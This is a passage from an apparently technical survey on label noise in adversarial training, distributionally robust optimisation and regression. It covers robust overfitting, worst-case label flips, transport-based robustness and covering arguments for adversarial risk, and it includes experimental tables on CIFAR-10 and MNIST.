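Dong and colleagues also give an example in which the original labels are certain but the altered image has only a 90% chance of belonging to the original class. Copying the original labels to the altered images then introduces at least about 10% label noise. This makes the model overconfident, because it learns to be 100% sure where it should be 90% sure, so the remedy is to soften the labels. Random label flips make a model less confident than it should be, so the loss correction for them does the reverse.

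Their experiments concern robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, while it keeps rising on the training set. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the attack, they made adversarial changes to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a network on the fixed images in the ordinary way. With changes of up to 16/255, the network overfitted badly. It did not overfit on the original images, or on images with random noise of up to 80/255, a level chosen to give comparable test error. The overfitting therefore comes from the direction of the changes. This supports their account but doesn't prove that wrong labels are responsible, because adversarial changes differ from random noise in other ways too.

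The proposed remedy is to train a network adversarially, then use its predictions on the altered images as labels for a second network. The method softens these predictions and mixes them with the original labels, with the amount of softening and the mixing ratio chosen on validation data. On CIFAR-10, the mixture was 80% prediction and 20% original label. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, at the best point in training and at the end.

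| Dataset | Copied labels: best | Copied labels: end | New labels: best | New labels: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

On CIFAR-10, the new labels raise final accuracy by 7.4 points but best accuracy by only 1.7. Most of the gain in final accuracy comes from preventing the decline late in training, which early stopping would also do.

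### Later explanations of robust overfitting

More recent work also traces the damage to certain training examples, but gives a different explanation of what is wrong with them. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 networks of each of four types on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods with ten random starts each. They counted the training images that all 60 networks of a given type got wrong at their most robust point. The count was 8,979 for a small network (MobileNet-V2), 5,217 for a medium one (ResNet-18) and 1,559 for a large one (WRN-34-10).

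If these images simply had wrong labels, a larger network shouldn't have been able to learn them without memorising. Lee and Chung conclude that the smaller networks can't represent the features that identify the images robustly. When trained to give confident answers, a small network fits accidental details of the images instead, and these details eventually outweigh what it has learned. The 1,559 images that even the large network fails on could still include some whose labels are no longer correct after the attack.

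Their account also explains why a more robust teacher sometimes produces a worse student in adversarial distillation, where a network learns from the predictions of a robust teacher. Lee and Chung prove in a simplified model that a confident teacher leads the student to memorise images the student can't learn, while an uncertain teacher doesn't. Dong and colleagues' new labels may therefore work because they are less confident, whether or not the original labels were wrong.

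Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, focus on examples close to the decision boundary. The linear formula shows why an attack affects these examples most. The slope of the logistic loss determines how strongly an example pulls on the weights. If an attack lowers every margin by 0.5, the slope rises from 0.38 to 0.50 for an example with a margin of 0.5, but only from 0.018 to 0.029 for an example with a margin of 4. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this result for linear classifiers.

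In one CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to rise after a cut in the learning rate. At the same time, accuracy under attack on test images began to fall rapidly. Dropping hard images improved accuracy under attack by more than it improved ordinary training. Because the right number to drop is hard to find, the researchers kept all the images and softened each image's label in proportion to the image's difficulty.

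Researchers still disagree about where better labels should come from. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) describes one method that takes them from a network trained on unaltered images, and several others that treat such predictions as harmful and instead use those of a larger, adversarially trained network. Changing the labels seems to help in general, and *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports better robustness and a better balance between robustness and clean accuracy.

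Human disagreement about labels supports part of the label-noise account. Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, which contains many people's labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. They scored an image's uncertainty as one minus the share of people who chose its assigned label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. An image labeled cat that 60% of people call a cat and 30% call a dog scores 0.7. Images that leading models got wrong had much higher scores than randomly chosen ones. Zhang and Evans suggest letting a model decline to answer when the label is uncertain.

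### Response noise and input attacks in regression

In regression, the error caused by attacks on future inputs can be separated from the error caused by noise in the training outcomes. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) assumes that Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is an unknown smooth function and ξ is random noise with mean zero. The training data contain this noise but are otherwise unaltered. After training, an attacker moves each new input by at most r, and the loss is the squared difference between the estimate at the moved input and f at the original one.

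They ask how small any method can make this loss in the worst case over all functions of a given smoothness. With n examples and d features, the answer, up to constants, is

r^(2·min(β, 1)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)),

where β measures smoothness. A function with β = 1 has a limited slope, and a larger β means that it is smoother still. The second term is the usual error from estimating f with noisy outcomes. The first comes from the attack and doesn't shrink with more data.

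With one feature and β = 1, the sum is r² + n^(−2/3). For 1,000 examples, the estimation term is 0.01, so an attack of size 0.05, which adds 0.0025, makes little difference. For a million examples, the estimation term is 0.0001, so the attack term dominates. The critical size, where the two terms are equal, is n^(−1/3) here, or 0.1 for 1,000 examples and 0.01 for a million. With ten features, estimation is much harder, and the critical size for 1,000 examples rises to about 0.56.

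The proof of the upper bound splits the error at a moved input x′ into the estimation error at x′ and the change in the function, f(x′) − f(x). The second part is the regression counterpart of a label that changes as the input moves. If the correct answer is f(x′) rather than f(x), this part disappears and a good estimator's error tends to zero with more data, just as the adversarial risk of the true rule dropped from 0.1 to 0.

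Low average error on unaltered inputs doesn't guarantee low error under attack, however. Peng and Yang give an example of an estimator that is wrong only at a huge number of isolated points, which leaves its ordinary error unaffected. Its error under attack never converges, for the same reason the reversed intervals were dangerous. Their own estimator reaches the best possible rate without a min-max objective. It fits simple curves to nearby data and, when the attack is large, widens the neighbourhoods in proportion to r.

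Comparing the prediction with the recorded outcome Y instead of f(X) adds at most the average size of the noise, in the case of absolute error. The attack can't increase that extra amount, but the noise can change which model is best. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, provide a case simple enough to calculate. Let the inputs follow a bell curve, with uncorrelated features of variance 1, and let θ₀ be the true coefficients. An attacker with a Euclidean limit of δ can increase the absolute error of a linear prediction by δ‖θ‖, again because of the dual norm. The average squared error is therefore

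s² + 2·c·δ·s·‖θ‖ + δ²‖θ‖², with s = ‖θ − θ₀‖ and c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

Shrinking the coefficients slightly from θ₀ lowers the last term but raises the middle one, and the total falls only if δ is above 0.80. Below that, the true coefficients are also the most robust. Above 1.25, the best choice is zero. If we compare the prediction with an outcome that has Gaussian noise of variance σ², the s in the middle term becomes √(s² + σ²). A small amount of shrinkage barely increases this square root, so some shrinkage is best against any attack, however weak.

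The attack also makes the best coefficients harder to estimate. Without response noise, ordinary regression recovers θ₀ exactly once there are enough examples. Xing and colleagues prove that for some attack sizes, the squared error in estimating the most robust coefficients is at least of order p·R²/n even without response noise, where p is the number of features and R limits the size of θ₀. This error arises because the most robust coefficients also depend on how the inputs vary together, which must be estimated. Collecting more inputs without labels can reduce it, but not the p·σ²/n error that response noise contributes.

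## What happens if labels are also guarded against the worst case?

Adversarial training searches for the worst input and keeps the recorded label. An analyst who distrusts the labels could search over them too, and choose the model that does best under the worst labels the true data might have had. Lyu and Tsang (2019), in *Curriculum Loss*, give the same reason for this as Chan and colleagues. If the clean distribution is among those close to the corrupted data, the worst risk over all of those distributions is an upper bound on the clean risk.

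The reasoning is sound, but the bound can be so loose that the model minimizing it has learned nothing. How loose it is depends on which label changes the adversary may make and how heavily each is penalized.

### Free flips

Suppose the adversary sees the model and may then choose any label for every example. For a linear classifier, flipping the label turns the margin y(w·x) into its negative. The usual losses fall as the margin grows, so the worst label is always the one that makes the margin −|w·x|. Under the logistic loss, each example then costs

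ln(1 + e^|w·x|).

The worst-case logistic loss reaches its minimum, ln 2 ≈ 0.69, only when w·x = 0. Setting w = 0 therefore minimizes the loss on every example, and training returns a model that gives both classes a probability of one half for every input. More data can't help, because the adversary overwrites every label. Under the 0–1 loss, every classifier is wrong on every example, so all classifiers have the same worst-case loss.

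Worst-case inputs do much less damage than worst-case labels. In the running example, an attacker with a limit of 0.1 can move x = 0.9 only as far as 0.8, and the moved input still reveals the label. A binary label can't change by a small amount, so limiting the size of each change does nothing, and the analyst has to limit how many labels change instead. Numerical responses can change by small amounts, so limiting the size of each change makes sense for them.

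### Worst-case errors in a numerical response

The regression version is older than adversarial training. In *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019) credit El Ghaoui and Lebret, for their 1997 work on robust least squares, with discovering that protecting against worst-case data errors amounts to penalizing the coefficients.

Let X be the table of recorded inputs, with one row per example, and let y be the list of responses. The residuals are r = y − Xw. The adversary adds ΔX to the inputs and Δy to the responses, and the square root of the sum of all the squared changes may not exceed ρ. The new residuals are

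r + Δy − ΔX·w.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the added part has length at most ρ√(‖w‖² + 1). The adversary reaches this length by pointing the added part along r, so the worst length of the residuals is

‖r‖ + ρ√(‖w‖² + 1).

If only the inputs can change, the worst-case residual length is ‖r‖ + ρ‖w‖, as derived earlier for a single feature. If only the responses can change, it is ‖r‖ + ρ. The penalty ρ doesn't depend on w, so the best fit is still ordinary least squares.

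Suppose there is a single input, and its recorded values form a vector of Euclidean length 10. Suppose also that ordinary least squares gives a slope of 2 and a residual vector of length 5, and let ρ = 5.

| What the adversary can change | Worst length of the residuals | Best slope |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ‖r‖ | 2.00 |
| Responses only | ‖r‖ + ρ | 2.00 |
| Inputs only | ‖r‖ + ρ\|w\| | 1.71 |
| Both, under the joint limit | ‖r‖ + ρ√(w² + 1) | 1.76 |

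The joint adversary flattens the line less than one that changes only inputs, because it uses part of its budget on the responses, where the harm is the same for every slope.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, show that this separation is general. If g measures the size of the residuals, an analyst can absorb any worst-case error in the responses by replacing g with

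ḡ(v) = max g(v + δ), over all permitted errors δ.

If labels are also guarded against the worst case, only the loss function changes, not the models. Iacovissi and colleagues showed the same for random label errors.

The new loss isn't always the old one plus a constant, however. Suppose every response can be off by up to γ, separately from the others. The worst squared error for a residual rᵢ is then (|rᵢ| + γ)², and the total over n examples is

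Σ rᵢ² + 2γ Σ |rᵢ| + nγ².

The middle term does depend on the fit. It adds absolute errors to the least-squares objective. Bertsimas and Copenhaver describe regression on absolute errors as generally better at handling errors in the responses, though not necessarily errors in the inputs. For the observations 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the best estimate is 2 − 0.6γ, so an interval of γ = 1 gives 1.4. The estimate reaches the median, 0, at γ = 10/3 and stays there for larger γ.

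Guarding against an adversary who shifts every observation by the same amount therefore moves this estimate away from the outlier, whereas the adversary who could delete one observation moved it from 2 to 2.5. The shift adds the same extra pull, 2γ, to each observation, so the extra pull of the four zeros outweighs that of the 10.

### A price for each flip

For binary labels, the analyst can limit the number of flips by charging for them. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues do this with DRO based on transport distance. The transport distance between two distributions, also known as the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance, is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other by moving probability from place to place. They set the cost of turning the example (x, y) into (x′, y′) at

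‖x′ − x‖ + κ if the labels differ, and ‖x′ − x‖ if they agree.

The label-flip cost κ is the input distance that counts the same as one label flip. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within transport distance ρ of the observed data, so the adversary can change examples by up to ρ on average. With κ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, it can flip a fifth of the labels, move every input by 0.1, or move a tenth of the inputs by a distance of 1. It can also combine these, for example by flipping a tenth of the labels and moving every input by 0.05.

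Computing the worst case looks hard, because the set contains infinitely many distributions. The standard device is a multiplier λ, which acts as a price per unit of transport. The worst-case loss equals the lowest value, over λ ≥ 0, of

λρ + the average over examples of max [ ℓ at (x′, y′) − λ·(cost of getting there) ].

For the logistic loss and a linear classifier, moving an input by a distance t raises the loss by at most t‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is again the dual norm, and costs λt. If λ is at least ‖w‖\*, moving an input never pays. If λ is lower, the adversary gains without limit by moving inputs further and further away, so such a price can't give the lowest value. That leaves two options for each example, keeping the label or flipping it. With mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ) for the margin and ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)), the whole problem becomes

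minimise λρ + (1/n) Σᵢ max{ ℓ(mᵢ), ℓ(−mᵢ) − κλ } over w and λ, subject to λ ≥ ‖w‖\*.

The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it exactly, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues derive similar programmes for other common losses.

Two extreme values of κ give familiar results. If κ is infinite, flipping never pays, the best price is λ = ‖w‖\*, and the objective is

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(mᵢ) + ρ‖w‖\*.

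This is ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues conclude that common forms of regularisation implicitly assume exact labels, an assumption they consider untenable in most applications. If κ is zero, the maximum is ℓ(−|w·xᵢ|), and the best model is again w = 0.

The penalty for infinite κ resembles the objective for adversarial inputs, but it adds the norm to the loss, whereas the adversarial objective uses the norm to reduce the margin inside the loss. For w = (2, −1), x = (0.5, 0.3) and a limit of 0.1 on each feature, the attack raised the logistic loss from 0.40 to 0.51. Transport-based DRO with ρ = 0.1 gives 0.40 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.70. The DRO loss is higher because ρ limits only the average movement, so the worst distribution moves a tiny share of one example extremely far, to where the logistic loss is steepest. Real inputs often can't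 go that far, since pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also give a version of their method that respects such bounds for piecewise linear losses.

For neural networks they can only bound the worst case from above. The penalty in their bound is ρ times the larger of the product of the sizes of the layers' weights and c/κ, where c depends on the largest output the network can give. When the weights are small enough that c/κ is larger, the penalty is constant and doesn't affect training. Protecting against label flips then changes the guarantee but not the model, much as response errors did in robust least squares.

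### Which labels does the adversary flip?

For the logistic loss, the gain from a flip has a simple form:

ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e^m) − ln(1 + e^(−m)) = m.

The adversary pays κλ for the flip, so it flips exactly those examples whose margin exceeds κλ. Each example therefore contributes

ℓ(m) + max(0, m − κλ)

to the objective. If κλ = 2, an example with margin 3 is worth flipping, because the flip adds 3 to the loss and costs 2. The adversary leaves an example with margin 0.5 alone. It also leaves one with margin −1 alone, since the model already gets that one wrong.

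When λ = ‖w‖\*, the adversary flips the labels of correctly classified examples that lie farther than κ from the decision boundary, because m/‖w‖\* is the distance from the input to that boundary. If flipping all of them would exceed the budget, λ rises until the adversary flips only a share ρ/κ of the examples, those with the largest margins.

The adversary flips the labels that the model fits most confidently, whereas label cleaning flags the ones the model fits worst. In the running example, for any model with a positive weight, label cleaning would flag the pair (0.37, −1), whose label contradicts the model. The adversary leaves that pair as it is and may instead flip (0.95, +1) to (0.95, −1), which has an extreme loss that any cleaning method would notice. The worst case thus consists of data that could be identified as corrupt using a roughly correct model, but the min-max objective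 has no step that rejects such data as implausible.

A different kind of ambiguity set leads to the same conflict. Lyu and Tsang consider an adversary who can give some examples more weight but can't change them, as in the example with five observations. The worst-case reweighting gives more weight to examples with a high loss, and many of those are mislabelled when the model is roughly correct.

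Lyu and Tsang avoid the problem by using the 0–1 loss. They cite a 2018 theorem by Hu and colleagues that, under this loss, the worst reweighted risk ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary risk, provided that the worst risk stays below 1. The analyst can then ignore the adversary and minimise the ordinary error rate. The same is true of label flips if inputs can't move. A classifier that disagrees with a share e of the recorded labels has a worst-case error rate of e + ρ/κ, capped at 1, and adding the same amount to every classifier's error rate doesn't change their ranking.

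Guarding against worst-case labels therefore affects the choice of model mainly when a smooth loss replaces the 0–1 loss, because an example predicted with high confidence can then incur a much larger loss than one predicted with low confidence. Lyu and Tsang propose a loss that comes closer to the 0–1 loss by selecting low-loss examples for training. For heavy noise, they also prune examples estimated to be mislabelled. Although their argument starts from the worst case, their method drops suspicious data, as the min-min objectives do.

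### How large must the radius be?

The worst-case loss is an upper limit on the clean risk only if the ambiguity set contains the clean distribution. To find the radius this requires, pair every recorded example with its true version. The inputs are the same and the labels differ with probability η, so undoing the flips costs κ for a share η of the examples. The transport distance between the noisy and the clean distribution is therefore at most

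ηκ.

The calculation doesn't depend on which labels are wrong. It holds whether flips are random, depend on the input or are chosen by an adversary. The analyst therefore needs only the average noise rate, not the rate for each class, or even each input, that loss correction requires.

The distance can be smaller than ηκ, because moving an input near the decision boundary across it may add less to the distance than changing the input's label. In the running example with η = 0.2 and κ = 0.5, ηκ is 0.1 and the exact distance is 0.0875.

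The radius must also cover sampling error, because the ball is centred on n examples and not on the distribution that produced them. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use a result that applies when extreme inputs are very rare. With d features, the radius needed to contain the source of the data with high probability shrinks roughly as

n^(−1/(d+1)).

With ten features, halving the ball's radius takes about 2,000 (2¹¹) times as many examples. Requiring the ball to contain the true distribution is stricter than necessary, since the worst-case loss can exceed the true loss even when the ball misses that distribution. If the size of the weights has suitable upper and lower limits, a radius shrinking at close to 1/√n is provably enough, so four times the data roughly halves it. In a simulation with 20 features, the radius needed shrank at about this rate without any limits on the weights.

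These results concern the distribution that produced the training data, which here is the noisy one. By the triangle inequality, a ball that also contains the clean distribution needs a radius of at most

ηκ + (sampling allowance).

Adding ε to this radius extends the guarantee to attacks that move each future input by up to ε, because they shift the distribution by at most ε. One min-max objective can therefore cover both wrong training labels and altered inputs. The sampling allowance disappears as the data grow, but ηκ doesn't, because the true labels can't be recovered from any amount of data if the flips can follow any pattern.

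The guarantee can still be worthless, as the running example shows. Suppose the classifier is linear with a single weight w, so that every positive w gives the true rule, and data are unlimited. The average of yx is 0.3, so the recorded labels are still informative, and ordinary logistic regression on the noisy data finds a positive weight.

If ρ = ηκ, the adversary can flip up to 20% of all labels. For a positive w, it flips the correct labels with |x| above 0.75, which make up 20% of all labels because that region holds 25% of the inputs and 80% of its labels are correct. Every label in that region is then wrong, as are 40% of labels overall. The average of yx falls by 0.35, to −0.05. The slope of the logistic loss at w = 0 is minus half this average, so it is positive. Because the loss is convex, every positive weight has a higher loss on these data than w = 0. Negative weights already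 have a higher loss than w = 0 on the recorded data. The min-max answer is therefore w = 0, which gives each label probability 1/2 and guarantees a loss of 0.69.

No choice of κ avoids this, because the radius grows in proportion to κ, so the adversary can always make the same flips. The smaller radius of 0.0875 also gives w = 0. The same calculation gives w = 0 at any noise rate above about 18%.

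The ambiguity set is too large because it contains every pattern of flips at the given rate, while the actual flips were spread evenly. Loss correction uses the fact that they were spread evenly and finds the true rule. An analyst who doesn't know this can choose a smaller radius, which may well produce a better classifier, but the worst-case loss is then no longer an upper bound on the clean risk.

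### Flip costs and worst-case data on MNIST

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues tested finite values of κ on the MNIST handwritten digits. They trained linear classifiers on 500 images to separate pairs of similar digits (1 and 7, 3 and 8, 4 and 9), tested them on about 12,000 others, and averaged the results over 100 trials. They used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m). With this loss, the adversary again gains more by flipping confident examples.

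Of the values 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and infinity, κ = 0.25 gave the best accuracy for all three pairs at every radius. The distance between two images is the largest change to any pixel, and pixel values run from 0 to 1, so at κ = 0.25 a label flip counts as much as changing every pixel by a quarter of its range. No two images are more than 1 apart, so if κ were above 1, turning an image of a 3 into an image of an 8 would count as a smaller change than relabeling it.

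In a second experiment, they chose κ by cross-validation from the same values and allowed curved decision boundaries. The table shows average accuracy on test images for two types of boundary.

| Digits | Polynomial, κ infinite | Polynomial, κ chosen | Gaussian, κ infinite | Gaussian, κ chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 98.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| 3 and 8 | 95.2% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
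| 4 and 9 | 95.0% | 96.5% | 96.8% | 96.9% |

The gains are clear for the polynomial type and very small for the Gaussian type, which was already better. On ten small datasets from other fields, with the same distance measure, a finite κ scored higher than ordinary regularisation on eight and lower on two. Most of the differences were under one point.

The researchers didn't add any wrong labels in these tests, so we can learn little about label noise from the results. The gains more likely came from the term max(0, m − κλ), or its counterpart for the hinge loss, which discourages extreme confidence. Lee and Barber found that a few random label flips have a similar effect and can help when data are scarce, and 500 images is a small sample.

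They also fixed a classifier for the digits 3 and 8, took ten training images, and computed the worst-case distribution for radii from 0 to 1. In each case the adversary turned every training image into exactly one altered image instead of spreading it over several. With infinite κ, the images became more distorted as the radius grew, and the labels did not change. With κ = 0, label changes did not count toward the radius, and flipping a label increases the loss whenever the classifier is right. The result is a clearly written 3 labeled 8, which a person checking the data would correct at once.

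### Federated classification and noisy responses

In *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026) train a classifier to diagnose machine faults from data held at several industrial sites. The learning is federated, so each site trains on its own data and sends only model updates to a central server. Each site has its own transport ball, with the same flip cost κ for changing any class into any other. The ambiguity set consists of weighted mixtures of distributions from these balls. It could in principle allow a larger radius at a site with worse labels, but the experiments use the same settings at every site.

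One test uses 1,600 simulated training examples from pumps that are healthy or have one of three faults. The researchers flipped 15% of the training labels at random, added noise to the inputs and shifted some of the test inputs. One version of the method, which adds random noise to each update to protect the privacy of individual records, uses κ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.1. Undoing the flips moves the training distribution a distance of at most 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, so the ball includes the data with clean labels and leaves 0.025 of the radius for sampling error and the changes to the inputs.

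The version without privacy protection uses κ = 2 and a radius of 0.01. Undoing the flips directly would move the distribution a distance of 0.3, thirty times the radius, so the ball has room to correct only 0.5% of the labels this way. The ball could still contain the clean distribution if moving inputs reached it over a much shorter distance, averaging less than 0.07 per wrong label. This setting is therefore better understood as regularisation than as a guarantee about the clean labels.

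The private version was more accurate than private forms of ordinary federated training in most tests, and its gains were largest when the privacy noise was strong. The pump test combines wrong labels, noisy inputs and a shift between training and use, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain comes from protection against label errors. Hiding a record also takes more noise when the flip cost κ is high, because the amount by which one record can change the multiplier λ is proportional to κ.

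Transport-based DRO also applies to regression. For losses that grow no faster than the absolute error, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that the worst case adds a penalty of ρ times the dual norm of the coefficients with −1 appended, the same −1 that produced the 1 under the root in robust least squares. If changing a response by one unit costs κ, the penalty works out as

ρ·max( ‖w‖\*, 1/κ ).

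The adversary uses its whole allowance on whichever kind of change, to the inputs or to the responses, does more harm per unit of allowance. When the coefficients are small, changing the responses does more harm. The penalty is then the constant ρ/κ, so the fit is the same as without any protection. A low κ therefore weakens the regularisation.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, identify the same weakness in a problem where a firm decides how much stock to hold before it knows the demand. They measure how fast the worst-case cost rises as the ambiguity set starts to grow. For transport distance, this rate is the same whatever the firm decides, so the robust objective penalises every stock level equally and gives the firm no reason to change its decision. They call transport distance a poor choice for this problem.

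*Dual-Granularity Learning for Regression with Continuous Noisy Labels* (Guo, Wang and Yi, 2026) studies regression with unreliable recorded responses and considers the worst case only as an extension. The worst case is taken over all distributions of inputs and noisy responses within a transport distance ρ of the data. With Euclidean distance and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to a threshold τ and linear beyond it, this adds a penalty of ρτ√(‖w‖² + 1).

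For their theorem, they replace this with the more common penalty on ‖w‖², which leaves out the responses. The coefficients then have an error of order √(d/n), the same as without the penalty, so the pessimistic extension doesn't improve the rate. Their main method instead takes a min-min approach, estimating an error for each response and fitting the model to what remains. Each estimated error must be less than τ, because otherwise real signal could be removed as noise.

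## Does label noise make a model easier to attack?

Label noise makes a model easier to attack if the model fits the wrong labels. A model that reproduces a wrong label is wrong at that input, and an attacker can perturb nearby, correctly classified inputs so that the model misclassifies them too. A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including the mislabelled ones. Large neural networks often interpolate and still classify ordinary test inputs well, which researchers call benign overfitting.

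In the running example, suppose a classifier follows the true rule everywhere except at the training inputs, where it returns the recorded label. Its clean risk is zero, because a new input almost never coincides exactly with a training input. An attacker who can move x = 0.5 by up to 0.1 can reach a tenth of all inputs. A fifth of the labels are wrong, so each training example has a 2% chance of being both mislabeled and within reach. With 100 training examples, the chance that the attacker can reach at least one mislabeled example is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. With 200 it is 98%. As the training set grows, the adversarial risk approaches 100% while the clean risk stays at zero.

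### The covering calculation

The same reasoning works for inputs with many features. Take a ball of radius ε/2, so that any two inputs in it are at most ε apart, and suppose it holds 0.1% of the data. At a noise rate of η = 0.05, a training example lands in the ball with a wrong label with probability 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005. Among 50,000 examples the expected number is 2.5, and the chance of at least one is

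1 − (1 − 0.00005)^50,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.92.

If every input in the ball has the same true label, a model that fits a single wrong label there is vulnerable to attack on all of them. If the whole distribution consists of 1,000 separate balls like this one, an attacker succeeds on about 92% of inputs on average, even though 95% of the training labels are correct.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) turned this calculation into a theorem in *How benign is benign overfitting?* Reaching all 1,000 balls with 95% confidence takes 1,000/0.05 × ln(1,000/0.05), or about 198,000 examples. The theorem assumes that such well-filled balls exist and that each contains only one class, which is hard to verify for real images.

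Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed both assumptions. They require that the training examples are independent, that the input determines the true label, that each label flips with the same probability η, and that the classifier interpolates. Choose any bounded, closed region of the input space, and let μ be the share of inputs it holds. Its covering number N is the smallest number of balls of radius ε/2 that cover it. If the number of training examples is at least

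(8N/(μη)) · ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least μ/4. For a region that contains all inputs, that is 25%.

The factor of one quarter comes from discarding inputs in two steps. At least half of the inputs in the region belong to one class, so we keep only that class, which has a share of at least μ/2. We then discard every ball in which that class has a share below μ/(4N). There are N balls, so this removes less than μ/4 and leaves at least μ/4. Each remaining ball holds enough of the class that, with this many examples, it almost certainly contains an example from that class with a flipped label.

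In the running example, 20 intervals of width 0.1 cover all inputs, and the theorem guarantees an adversarial risk of at least 25% with about 5,300 examples. The direct calculation gave a much higher risk with far fewer examples, so the theorem's constants are loose.

Being able to choose the region helps when the data are clustered. If 20% of inputs lie in a single ball of radius ε/2, then N = 1, and at η = 0.05 about 3,000 examples guarantee an adversarial risk of 5%, however widely the other inputs are scattered.

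### Why the theorem can't explain real networks

The covering number grows exponentially with the number of features. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If an attacker can change each by 0.2 of its range, covering the set of all possible images takes 5⁷⁸⁴ balls, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, yet networks trained on versions of it with noisy labels are still vulnerable.

The gap remains even though real images fill only a small part of that space. If they lay on a k-dimensional surface, N would grow roughly as (1/ε)^k, and a fixed number of examples would give the same adversarial risk whenever η·ε^k was the same. Paleka and Sanyal checked this against published CIFAR-10 results for a large network, whose error under attack was about 80% both at η = 0.7 with ε = 0.001 and at η = 0.1 with ε = 0.004. Equating η·ε^k for the two settings gives 4^k = 7, so k would be about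 1.4, which is far too low for photographs.

A better proof can't fix this without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal give an example in which the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. Even with 1.01^d noisy examples, some classifier fits all of them and has adversarial risk that tends to zero as d grows. For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01^d is about 2 × 10¹³. The training points are so far apart that a classifier can confine each error to a tiny neighbourhood that almost no input can be perturbed into.

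So the vulnerability of real networks must depend on how they fit a wrong label. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with inputs that all lie on a line in a plane. One classifier fits each wrong label with a tiny interval on the line. Another fits it with a T-shaped region, whose narrow stem touches the line at the mislabelled point and whose wide head lies just above the line. The two classifiers agree on almost every input that occurs, but an attacker who can push inputs slightly off the line can fool the second one at every input under the head. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that networks behave more like the second classifier, since they vary smoothly in directions in which the data don't vary. They offer this only as an illustration, and they only conjecture that a guarantee with realistic sample sizes holds for simple networks.

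### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Sanyal and colleagues tested the mechanism on a problem built from two images, a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1. They produced 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels, flipped some of the labels, and trained a small network. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 64/255, about a quarter of its range.

When the pixel noise was weak, the examples of each class were nearly identical, so the network couldn't memorise the flipped labels, and its error was low with or without an attack. When the pixel noise was strong (a variance of 1), the network fitted every flipped label. Over a range of flip rates, its test error without an attack stayed very close to zero while its error under attack jumped.

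Two further observations fit the covering argument. In the network's internal representation, most of the successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class. After 20 training steps, the network already separated the classes well but had not yet memorised the wrong labels, and there were far fewer adversarial examples than after 160 steps, by which time it had memorised them.

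In one experiment, a network with four convolutional layers was trained for 60 epochs on the full MNIST dataset, with random labels on a share of the training images. As that share increased, the error under attack rose sharply, while the ordinary test error rose much more slowly.

Adversarial training prevents some of the fitting of noisy labels. With random labels on 15% of the MNIST training set, an ordinary network fitted every label. A network trained adversarially, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, failed to fit 997 labels, 994 of which were random. But 15% of 60,000 is 9,000 images, and about 8,100 of those would have a wrong label after random assignment, so the adversarially trained network still fitted roughly seven in eight of the wrong labels.

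Label noise can make a model easier to attack because a classifier can be safe at two inputs with different labels only if they are more than 2ε apart. In the running example, mislabeled points soon lie within 0.2 of correctly labeled ones, so adversarial training can't fit them all. In MNIST, by contrast, pixels are mostly close to black or white, so two different images usually differ by nearly the full range in at least one pixel, which is more than the required 0.6.

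Sanyal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with no added noise and measured its accuracy on unaltered images. They limited the Euclidean size of the attacks used in training.

| Accuracy on | No attacks in training | Attacks of size 0.25 | Attacks of size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 99.98% | 97.23% | 86.03% |
| Test images | 95.25% | 92.77% | 81.62% |

Sanyal and colleagues inspected the training errors of robust networks by hand and found mislabelled images that ordinary networks had fitted. They checked only the robust networks' errors, so their search can't be used to estimate how many wrong labels those networks did fit. They also found correctly labelled but unusual images, such as a rare kind of cat. Adversarial training seems unable to distinguish these from mislabelled images, and Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of its lower test accuracy to this, because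 the test set contains similar rare cases.

### Human errors do less damage than random ones

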